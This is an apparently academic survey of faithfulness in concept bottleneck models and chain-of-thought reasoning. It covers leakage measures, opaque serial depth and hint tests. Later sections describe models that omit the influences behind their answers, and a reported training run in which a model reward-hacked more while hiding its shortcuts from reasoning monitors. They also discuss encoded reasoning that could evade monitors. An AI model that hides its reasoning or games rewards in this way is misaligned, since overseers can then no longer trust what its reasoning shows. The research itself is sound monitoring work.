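Suppose a quarter of our photographs show robins, a quarter show crows and half show cats, and the only concept is "has wings". The encoder gives robins a score of 0.91, crows 0.97 and cats 0.05. If we count anything above 0.5 as "yes", concept accuracy is 100 percent. The second function outputs "cat" below 0.5, "robin" between 0.5 and 0.94, and "crow" above 0.94, so it gets every label right.

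The guarantee holds, since the label depends only on the wing score. But having wings can't distinguish a robin from a crow, so the true concept allows at most 75 percent accuracy. The rest of the model's accuracy comes from the gap between scores of 0.91 and 0.97, which has nothing to do with wings. If a user confirms that a robin has wings and sets the score to 1, the model changes its correct answer to "crow".

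Joint training encourages the model to encode extra information in its concept scores. With the usual logarithmic loss, giving a robin a score of 0.91 instead of 0.97 on a concept it has raises the concept loss by only 0.06 nats, while telling robins from crows can lower the label loss on a bird by 0.69 nats. In Koh and colleagues' joint bird model, the weight on the concept loss, λ, was 0.01, so the increase counted for even less in the total loss.

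*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumor grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. In training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the tumor grade score. A doctor who then corrects the grade would unknowingly change that information too.

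### Formal measures of leakage

Leakage is information in a concept's score that goes beyond the concept's intended meaning. Parisini and colleagues distinguish task leakage, which is extra information about the label, from interconcept leakage, which is extra information about other concepts. They measure both with mutual information. H(y) is the uncertainty about y in bits, and I(a; y) is how much of it disappears once we know a. For a concept with true value cᵢ and score ĉᵢ,

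task leakage = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

In the wings example, the uncertainty about the label is 1.5 bits. The true concept removes 1 bit by separating cats from birds, while the score removes all 1.5. Task leakage is therefore 0.5/1.5, or one third.

For a pair of concepts,

interconcept leakage = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Suppose we add the concept "is black", which is true of the crows and half of the cats, and the model always scores it correctly as 0 or 1. Half of the animals with wings are black, and so are half of those without, so the true concepts carry no information about each other. But a wing score of 0.91 or 0.97 shows whether a bird is black, and interconcept leakage is 0.5/√1.5, or about 0.41. This leakage can help the model, which could use the wing score to recognize a crow even if the "is black" score were wrong.

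These formulas compare one or two concepts at a time. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead measure I(y; ĉ | c), the information that all the scores together add about the label once all the true concepts are known. They estimate it by comparing a classifier trained on the true concepts with one trained on the true concepts plus the scores. In artificial data with a known source of leakage, the estimate generally fell as leakage was reduced. It was occasionally negative, which the true quantity cannot be, so there is reason to be cautious about small values.

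The two kinds of leakage may share a cause. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) studies a bottleneck that classifies news articles from text and images with 98.1 percent accuracy, compared with 98.5 percent for the same network without a bottleneck. Concepts with more task leakage tended to have more interconcept leakage, and the concepts the model detected worst had the most task leakage.

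### Signs of leakage in trained models

The simplest sign that a concept bottleneck carries extra information is accuracy above what the true concepts allow. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on pictures of clothing with an incomplete list of eight concepts. The list did not distinguish T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, which all counted as "tops". A classifier that used the true concepts reached 60 percent accuracy, but an ordinary concept bottleneck reached 91.2 percent. When the researchers corrected its concepts, its accuracy fell to about the level the true concepts allow.

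Kalampalikis and colleagues then let each class draw only on relevant concepts, so the prediction "shirt" could no longer use small variations in the score for "shoes". Accuracy fell to about 57 percent, and the excess disappeared. But this test can miss leakage when the true concepts are highly informative. On the bird task, the true concepts allow 100 percent accuracy, which no model can exceed, yet some corrections still made an ordinary bottleneck less accurate.

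Correcting a model's concepts can reveal differences that don't show up in the usual scores. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with almost identical concept and label accuracy. For the shortfall in the table, every concept is set to its true value. The shortfall is how far the model's label accuracy then falls below that of the same kind of second function trained on true concepts.

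| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Shortfall after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table | Probabilities as scores | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Artificial table | Unbounded scores | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| Simple 2D shapes | λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| Simple 2D shapes | λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| Simple 3D scenes | λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
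| Simple 3D scenes | λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

The information measures detected the difference in all three pairs. Across eight datasets, including photographs of birds and skin lesions, the correlation between task leakage and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. A model that responds well to corrections may still leak, because correcting a score can improve the label even if the old score contained information beyond its named concept.

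Giving concepts more weight in training reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. Training the two functions independently and rounding every score to 0 or 1 was the most reliable remedy, and it brought both measures close to zero. Rounding alone may not be enough, since Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found some leakage, though weaker, even with rounded scores. The pattern of errors across several yes-or-no scores can carry a hidden signal.

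### The argument that there was never a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards each score for containing its concept but does not penalize any other information in it. In the worst case, a single score could encode the whole input and still satisfy the objective.

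They add the missing term, which penalizes the distance between a score and a fixed target for the concept's true value. The target is 3 if a yes-or-no concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the wings example, this would push the scores for robins and crows closer together.

To measure the effect, they withheld some image properties from the concept list and tested how much information about those properties remained in the scores. The first dataset below, MPI3D, shows an object in a controlled scene, and the task is to name the object's shape. The second, CIFAR-10, contains ordinary photographs. The middle column gives the share of uncertainty about the withheld properties that the scores remove, beyond what the true concepts already explain.

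| Dataset | Model | Withheld information | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100% |
| MPI3D | Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% |
| MPI3D | With the strongest penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | 19.8% | 72.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Concept bottleneck | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | With the strongest penalty | 17.6% | 70.5% |

On MPI3D, every concept model had perfect concept accuracy, and the named concepts give little information about an object's shape. The fall in task accuracy from 99.9 to 24.9 percent therefore suggests that the ordinary bottleneck got most of its accuracy from leakage. The ordinary bottleneck also kept information that was useless for the task, removing 7.4 percent of the uncertainty about the object's vertical position, compared with none under the penalty.

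The remedy worked much less well on photographs, removing only about a twentieth of the withheld information. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult on such varied data. But their diagnosis doesn't depend on the remedy, because nothing in the original objective keeps the extra information out.

### Concepts that don't carry over to another dataset

A concept score can also be unfaithful without carrying extra information. Few datasets come with concept annotations, so researchers often build a bottleneck from a pretrained network. To build these post-hoc bottlenecks, they leave the network unchanged, learn a map from its activations to concept scores, and train a classifier on the scores. The concept labels come from a separate annotated dataset or from a vision-language model, which judges whether a phrase fits an image.

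Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, call the map faithful if it recovers the true concepts as well as possible on the images used for the task. Label accuracy is a poor test of this, because bottlenecks made of random directions predicted labels almost as accurately as bottlenecks of the same size with named concepts. Enough random directions preserve most of the information in the activations.

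They then used artificial pictures of objects with a known shape, color and texture. In the table below, "fixed rule" means replacing the trained classifier with the correct rule for mapping true concepts to one of the 36 classes.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, correct labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
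| Abstract patterns, correct labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Concepts learned from abstract patterns were 98 percent accurate on those patterns but only 77 percent accurate on the task. For example, a detector that learns "striped" from images covered in stripes might miss a small striped square. This can happen even if its output is only yes or no and carries no hidden information about the class. The trained classifier masks the problem because it adapts to whatever the scores measure, while the fixed rule relies on each score measuring the concept it is named after.

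Random labeling errors did little harm because, unlike systematic errors, they tend to average out in training. For example, if a vision-language model labels an image "boat" whenever it contains water, the map learns to detect water. Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text prompts, often failed to detect the concepts, and with its labels the fixed rule scored 2.8 percent, barely better than random guessing. Its developers trained it on natural photographs, so geometric shapes on a white background are an unusually hard test.

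Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no concept labels for the task. They train another classifier to tell activations from the two datasets apart. The more easily it does so, the larger the error they expect when concepts are transferred from one dataset to the other. On the artificial pictures, this measure correlated with the actual errors at more than 0.9.

### A defense of leakage

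The proposals to eliminate leakage assume that the named concepts are enough for the task. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that they rarely are. If the list of concepts omits "has scales", a strict bottleneck will struggle to recognize reptiles, however well it detects the concepts on the list. We then have to accept a less accurate model or let information from outside the list affect the prediction.

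Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localization. Sufficiency means the model keeps the information about the label that the named concepts leave out. Localization means the model's information about a concept lies in the part of its representation that a correction changes, separate from the leaked information. The wing score fails the second condition because a correction overwrites the species information along with the concept. To encourage both conditions, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term for the label loss computed with every named concept set to its true value.

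The main example is a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unlabeled values that can carry any information. It reached 73.3 percent accuracy, compared with 47.6 percent for a strict bottleneck that used only the same 22 concepts. The two models detected the concepts about equally well, and correcting the concepts helped the model with unlabeled values more.

The leaky model also seemed to use the named concepts in a similar way to the strict model. On average, 4.31 of its five largest weights for each species were also among the strict model's five largest. The overlap was 4.45 between two strict models trained from different random starts, and only 2.01 between the strict model and a leaky model trained without the extra training term.

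This comparison doesn't show how much the other 517 values contribute, since many small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The gain of almost 26 points comes largely from information that no named concept carries. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial but replies that a strict bottleneck with the same concepts explains no more and is far less accurate. This is a good reason to use the leaky model, as long as users don't mistake the named concepts for the whole explanation.

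Reporting the size of the unexplained part would help. Kalampalikis and colleagues measure it in a model with a similar side channel by dividing the model's predictive power between the concepts and the channel. Randomly switching off the channel during training raised the concepts' share, and models with a higher share gained more from corrections.

### Partial corrections that do harm

A user is unlikely to check every concept, so a model should also improve when only some of them are corrected. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that the two conditions for benign leakage, localization and sufficiency, don't ensure this. Correcting only some concepts can do arbitrarily large harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency almost holds.

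For example, suppose a model sometimes gets "is black" wrong, and one of its unlabeled values marks these errors. The second function reverses the concept whenever the mark is present, so the label is always right. If a user corrects the concept, the mark remains, and the second function reverses the corrected value. Training on fully corrected examples would discourage this, but the model might still go wrong when a user corrects only some concepts.

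Verghese and colleagues tested 80 lists of 50 concepts on the bird photographs, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if the average loss at any point rose above its starting value. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the loss on average, but 91.2 percent of the orders were harmful. A second term, which penalizes any single correction that raises the loss, lowered the harmful share to 51.4 percent.

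The harm was frequent but small. The largest rise in loss along the way averaged 0.0054 with the first term alone and 0.0004 with both. Accuracy before any corrections stayed at about 78 percent. Harm was more common when the concept list left out more of what mattered for the task.

Leakage may not be the only cause when error rises after a few corrections. Correcting one concept but not a related one can produce a combination of scores that was absent from the second function's training data, much as patching can produce unnatural activations. Such a rise is therefore weaker evidence of leakage than a shortfall after all the concepts are corrected.

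### Concept layers inside language models

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a concept layer into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. They first assembled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. The layer sits just before the model scores the possible tokens, so each token's score is exactly

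sum of the concepts' contributions + residual

where the residual is the part that no concept accounts for. Suppose the token "goal" gets 2 from the concept "sports", 0.5 from "finance" and 0.3 from the residual. Its score is 2.8, and we know without running the model that removing "sports" would lower it to 0.8.

Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness by two conditions. Agreement means that an explanation predicts the effects of a specified set of interventions to within a stated tolerance. Validity means that training has prepared the model for those interventions. Steerling-8B, for instance, was trained to fill in masked tokens, so it is prepared for tests that mask a word to measure its importance. Edits to a concept must stay within the range of values that the model normally produces or that occurred in training. By this standard, a chain of thought isn't automatically faithful,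 because ordinary training doesn't tie the text to the computation that produces the answer.

They also require that an inherently interpretable model have an accurate description of each concept, and that the concepts account for a stated share of the prediction. They treat leakage as a failure of the description. If the variable called "sports" also encodes gender, the sum still correctly predicts the effect of removing that variable, but the name describes only part of what we removed.

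The concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow over a thousandfold range of training compute. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual.

These results show that a concept layer is practical at this scale, but the exact sum covers only the last step of the calculation. The transformer computes the concept values in earlier layers that the sum doesn't explain, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is understandable. The sum predicts how an edit changes the scores at one step, but not how it changes the whole text that follows. Better concept prediction doesn't rule out leakage either, since the wing score identified wings perfectly and still revealed the species.

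## Chain of thought as working state and as explanation

Like the scores in a concept bottleneck, a model's chain of thought is part of the computation that produces the output, because the model takes this text as input while generating the rest. The text can contain everything the model needs to continue and still misdescribe how the model works, even though readers naturally take it as an account of how the model reached its answer.

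### What the tokens determine

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe text generation as one function that runs again and again. If Sₖ is the sequence of tokens after k steps, starting with the user's prompt, then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where M is the model, including its random choice of a token, and ⊕ appends that token to the sequence.

With the weights fixed, the tokens so far determine the probability of every next token. Models store activations from earlier positions to save time, but a standard transformer can recompute them from the tokens, apart from small rounding differences. If we copied a question and half of the reasoning into a new session, the model would continue with the same probabilities, even if a person had written some of it. The tokens are therefore a complete state, containing everything about the past that can affect what comes next.

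This guarantee doesn't depend on what the words mean. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who solves a problem by adding one word at a time to a whiteboard. The notes must contain enough for the person to continue, but they can leave out mental arithmetic and be written in a private code.

Their other example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It calculates each number from the earlier ones and appends it to a list. The sixth is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. The program needs the earlier numbers to get 42, but the list doesn't show the multiplications and additions. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would serve equally well as working state but would mislead anyone who mistook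 its entries for the Catalan numbers.

So a complete state need not be a faithful explanation. Levy and colleagues go further and say that the reasoning text of language models is not a faithful explanation. This claim is empirical, and the experimental results are mixed.

Some experimental models reason in continuous vectors instead of words. One of them, Coconut, uses the final activation from each step as the input to the next. The visible text therefore doesn't hold the working state, and a single pass over it can't rebuild the vectors. We would have to store them or repeat every step in order.

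Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested Coconut and a similar method, CODI, by setting one of six such vectors to zero. On grade-school math problems, this changed the answer in 10 to 20 percent of cases or more for several models. On commonsense questions, the figure was mostly below 10 percent. Early vectors often influenced the last one directly, while in models trained to reason in text, each step mainly influenced the next. So even if each vector were translated well into a sentence, a reader who assumed that each sentence led to the next could be misled.

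### Opaque serial depth

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence in one pass. A longer calculation has to pass some intermediate results through tokens. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can perform without readable intermediate steps.

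To count operations consistently, they allow each one to combine at most two numbers. Adding four numbers then takes two rounds, and adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. Take a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

- The first layer multiplies and then sets negative values to zero, for a depth of 2.
- The second layer multiplies, adds four products in two rounds and sets negative values to zero, for a depth of 4.
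- The output multiplies and adds four products, for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. A different circuit might compute the same function in fewer rounds, so 9 is an upper bound on the minimum depth. Finding that minimum is generally infeasible for a large network, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, with input and output tokens as the readable points, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these bounds at the maximum text length:

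| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

Longer texts hardly change the bound. For the smallest model it is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds only 8. But if a model reasons in continuous vectors, its depth grows with every unreadable step, and a thousand such steps would give it about a thousand times the depth of a single pass.

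The result depends on which points count as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to the user. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a fixed standard. A point counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

1. The model first learned to produce outputs there by imitating material that people can understand, such as text or code.
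2. Developers have not added outputs without such a meaning.
3. Developers have not changed the model to treat those outputs as another kind of data. This excludes, for example, text that a natural language autoencoder has learned to use as an encoding of whole activations.

Sheffield and colleagues also count any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single operation, which merges many small steps into one. By this count, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954. Its 22 layers that attend to a limited stretch of text have a depth of 73 each, the 4 that attend to all of it have a depth of 79 each, and choosing a token adds 32. This bound is lower than the 4,490 for the same model because the counting rules are different. None of the open models with written reasoning that they examined had a depth above 17,000.

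A depth limit restricts how many operations can follow one another, but a single pass can still do a huge amount of work in parallel. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems, including certain kinds of planning, can't be solved at low depth. But these conjectures describe how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so we can't use them to determine whether a particular harmful plan fits within 1,954 sequential operations.

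The limit also forces information through tokens, but not necessarily in plain English. Sheffield and colleagues ignore ordinary later training so that developers can calculate the depth before training a model. The measure therefore stays the same if the reasoning turns into gibberish, or into a code like the list with 10 added to every number. One check for such codes is to paraphrase the reasoning and see whether the model still performs well. Sheffield and colleagues cite evidence that rewording sometimes reduces performance moderately. As with natural language autoencoders, the check would miss a code based on meaning.

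The measure can also overstate the danger. A repetitive calculation on just 16 numbers at a time, with no learned weights, accounts for 12,200 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. They also suggest that greater depth may help explain why OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier OpenAI models, but the cause is unclear.

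### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Even when a model has to write something down, its answer may not come from what it wrote. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) set three requirements for a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A.

- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning determines the answer, so H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer once we know the reasoning, is low.
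- **Completeness:** once we know the reasoning, the prompt tells us almost nothing more about the answer, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Suppose a model solves simple sums. When asked for 17 + 25, it writes "17 + 25 = 42" and answers 42, but it gets the answer directly from the prompt. The written sum always matches the answer, and the prompt gives no further information about the answer, so the reasoning is sufficient and complete. If we change the written result to 43 and the model still answers 42, the reasoning is not necessary. We can't see this in ordinary runs, because the prompt and the written result always agree.

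A model's answer can also depend on its written reasoning when that reasoning is incomplete. Suppose the model writes down the subtotal of a bill, then adds a delivery fee stated in the prompt without mentioning it. Changing the written subtotal changes the answer, but the fee also affects the answer and never appears in the reasoning.

These properties are easier to define than to measure. Jia and colleagues gave two models difficult science questions and examined cases where a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. According to four language models acting as judges, the hint's influence was acknowledged in 89.4 percent of these cases by Qwen3-8B and in 54.3 percent by a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Several automatic measures ranked the two models in the same order. But one measure of necessity, based on how much the answer's probabilities change when the model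 can't attend to its reasoning, incorrectly ranked them in the reverse order.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Experiments with hints shaped the early debate. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, trace these experiments to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that models justified their answers without mentioning the bias in the prompt that had caused those answers. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20 percent of the time.

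Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They asked a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint toward a randomly chosen different option. The hint was either the opinion of a "Stanford professor", a tag in the prompt's metadata, or black squares next to the suggested option. They counted only cases where the model switched to the suggested option. Random sampling was turned off, so the hint must have caused the switch.

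In at least 80 percent of these cases, the reasoning did not mention the hint. It almost never mentioned the metadata or the black squares. These percentages are approximate because a language model judged whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, and its judgments matched the researchers' own labels 80 percent of the time. Together with the 89.4 percent for Qwen3-8B, these results show that disclosure varies too much between models and hints for one figure to describe chain of thought in general.

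### Corrupted steps and task difficulty

A hint test shows what the reasoning leaves out. Researchers can test whether the model uses the steps it does write by changing one and seeing how the model continues. Because the tokens are a complete state, no stored memory of the original step can affect the continuation.

Jia and Mu started with problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly in several steps. They changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. For example, they might change a number in a calculation or insert a confident claim that a wrong option was right. The tests covered grade-school math (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU) and a set of harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

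| Tasks | Accuracy without edits | Ignored the error | Openly corrected it | Reached a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model followed the error more often on tasks that were harder for it. The type of edit doesn't explain this. Text edits led to wrong answers in only 6.5 percent of the math cases, while changed numbers did so in 64.5 percent of the multistep arithmetic cases from BIG-Bench Hard. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and, more weakly, in a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which followed errors less often on all kinds of tasks.

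When a written step contains an error, a wrong final answer is fairly good evidence that the step influenced the result. A right answer doesn't reliably show that the model ignored the step, because the model may have read the error and corrected it. Ignoring an error is also hard to distinguish from correcting it. Among the continuations that reached the right answer, the share classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4 to 89 percent, depending on the instructions given to the language model that judged them.

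Jia and Mu go too far in concluding that reasoning on easy tasks carries no signal for a monitor. The model could write down the steps it computes and still get the right answer when someone changes one of them, because it can redo an easy sum. The text would then be accurate but not necessary for the answer. Jia and Mu limit their own claim to whether the text controls the answer, and don't test whether it reflects the model's internal computation.

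### Checklists with one correct result

When someone edits free text, it is often unclear what the model should do next. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using tasks where an intermediate structure determines the answer. In one task, the model fills in a checklist for a student's chemistry answer and adds up the points. Suppose three items are worth 2, 3 and 5 points, and the model marks only the first two as true. The score should be 5, and if we then mark the third as true, it should change to 10.

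The other tasks used answers to fact-checking questions, queries about tables, and step-by-step records of running a program. For each of 12 models, the researchers checked whether the model's answer matched its own structure, then edited the structure and checked whether the new answer matched the edited version.

| Task | Matched its own structure, average | Matched both before and after the edit, average | The same two figures for Qwen3-235B |
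|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63% | 46% | 83%, 70% |
| Fact-checking | 70% | 46% | 45%, 10% |
| Questions about tables | 29% | 22% | 66%, 56% |
| Running a program | 46% | 23% | 74%, 16% |

The drop was largest for the biggest model on the programming task. More capable models may need the written record less because they can work out the program's output directly from the code.

Models generally followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that models fail to follow some edits because they detect them as mistakes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the corrections applied to structures the model had got wrong, which were probably the harder cases.

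Some failures were calculation errors. Most of the problem disappeared when Somov and colleagues had the model pass its structure to an external tool that calculated the answer. The tool receives only the structure, so it can't get the answer directly from the question. As in a concept bottleneck, the answer then depends on the written values by design, though the model may still have filled in those values for reasons that aren't written down.

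### Steps that look important and steps that matter

People and language models often judge a chain of thought by reading it and picking out the important steps. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text contains enough information to identify those steps. They stopped a model after each step, let it continue 50 times, and recorded the share of continuations that reached its original answer. They measured a step's importance as the change in that share from before the step to after it.

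In one geometry problem, a step that suggested checking the setup again had no effect. A similar-looking later step, which suggested checking a point's coordinates, uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from 52 to 94 percent.

For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B without its extended reasoning mode, only 1.8 percent of steps changed the chance by at least 10 percentage points. The best judge without special training scored one-ninth of the ceiling set by measurement noise. Training helped, especially on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. The trained judges reached about half the ceiling there, compared with 10 to 20 percent on reasoning that ended in a correct answer.

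This measure identifies the points where the outcome becomes more or less likely, but these are not necessarily the steps the answer depends on. An essential calculation that the model would write every time leaves the probability unchanged and scores zero. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) instead removes parts of the text and records how the probability of later parts changes. On grade-school math, this method predicted the effect of deletions 70 to 165 percent better than asking a language model which steps mattered. Both studies suggest that reading a step is a poor way to judge its influence.

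Du and colleagues also applied their measure to a hint test, in which Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning mode on, judged who was in the wrong in 100 personal disputes. The share of responses with at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer was 58 percent without a hint and only 15 percent with one. The hint usually settled the answer before the reasoning began, so even a response that mentions the hint may then give reasons that don't affect the answer.

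### Omission and falsehood

Zaman and Srivastava object to calling reasoning unfaithful just because it omits a hint. A short text can't list everything that affects a large network, so an account can be incomplete without being wrong. In the bill example, "the items cost 40 dollars" is true and contributes to the total, even though the text leaves out the delivery fee. The text would be false if it said there was no delivery fee, and misleading if it listed prices the model never used.

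To test their objection, Zaman and Srivastava applied other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test. In many settings, replacing the whole text with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases, and in one combination of model and hint it did so in 60 percent. In another test, they trained the model to forget individual reasoning steps, then checked whether its direct answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, it changed in at least half of the cases they could test, on every task and with every hint. These results show that reasoning can affect the answer even when it omits a hint, but not that the stated reasons are the actual ones, since text can affect an answer for reasons other than its literal meaning.

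Zaman and Srivastava also generated many responses to each question. They argue that a model that leaves out the hint only to save space should mention it in some of its other responses. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B mentioned it in at least one of 16 responses for close to 90 percent of questions, while the two Llama models stayed below 50 percent. When the hint was the metadata or the black squares, generating more responses hardly increased the share of questions where the models mentioned it.

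This support is weaker than it looks. If a model mentioned the hint in 13 percent of its responses to every question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be about 89 percent (1 − 0.87¹⁶). Someone who read only one response would still usually see no mention of the hint. The result shows that the model can disclose the hint, but a user needs to know whether the response they are reading does.

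Their last test separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the reasoning from the part that reaches the answer directly. They found that some of the effect can pass through reasoning that never mentions the hint. Such reasoning helps cause the answer, but it can still mislead readers by omitting the hint.

Suppose a professor's hint leads a model to write a bad argument for option B, and the argument then leads it to answer B. The argument passes all three of Jia and colleagues' tests because it determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing once we know the argument, and changing the argument changes the answer. But a reader would think the model chose B because of the argument, without knowing that the hint led the model to write it. The tests don't detect the hint's influence because they cover only the path from the reasoning to the answer, and the hint affects the reasoning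 itself.

Evidence from inside models also points to omissions in the chain of thought. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Removing these shared features lowered the probability of the answer, but the concepts that mattered most did not always appear in the reasoning. This last finding comes from a case study and relies on verbal labels for features, which can be wrong.

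How much an omission matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. A teacher checking a proof can judge the written steps without knowing what prompted them, but someone looking for cheating or hidden influence needs to know the omitted cause. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that separates faithfulness from monitorability for this reason. On that view, reasoning can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors.

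### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

Training can make omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a case in which Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that Google analyzed to estimate the effect of the penalty. Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61 percent. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

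Anyone who tracked only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46. The number with at least some mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80, so on that assumption the 61 percent fall mostly reflects less discussion of shortcuts.

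In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall, although it comes from one small run and one comparison. A disclosure rate measured before this kind of training may therefore not hold afterwards, even if the architecture and its opaque serial depth stay the same.

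## How errors accumulate across levels and inputs

If every step between two levels is exact, the whole chain is exact, but few of the explanations described so far meet that standard. A claim about a language model may rest on a sparse autoencoder that loses a little information, an algorithm that fits the features in most tests, and a label that is roughly right. Whether the total error is also small depends on how we measure it and on which inputs and interventions the tests cover.

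### Approximate abstraction

An approximate abstraction is a simpler causal model that agrees with a detailed one up to some error. To measure the error for an intervention i, we compute both sides of the equation for exact agreement and take the distance d between them:

error at i = d(τ(run of L under i), run of H under ω(i))

We also have to choose a distribution of interventions and a way to combine their errors, such as the average or the maximum. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) treat interchange intervention accuracy as a case of this scheme where each test has an error of 0 or 1.

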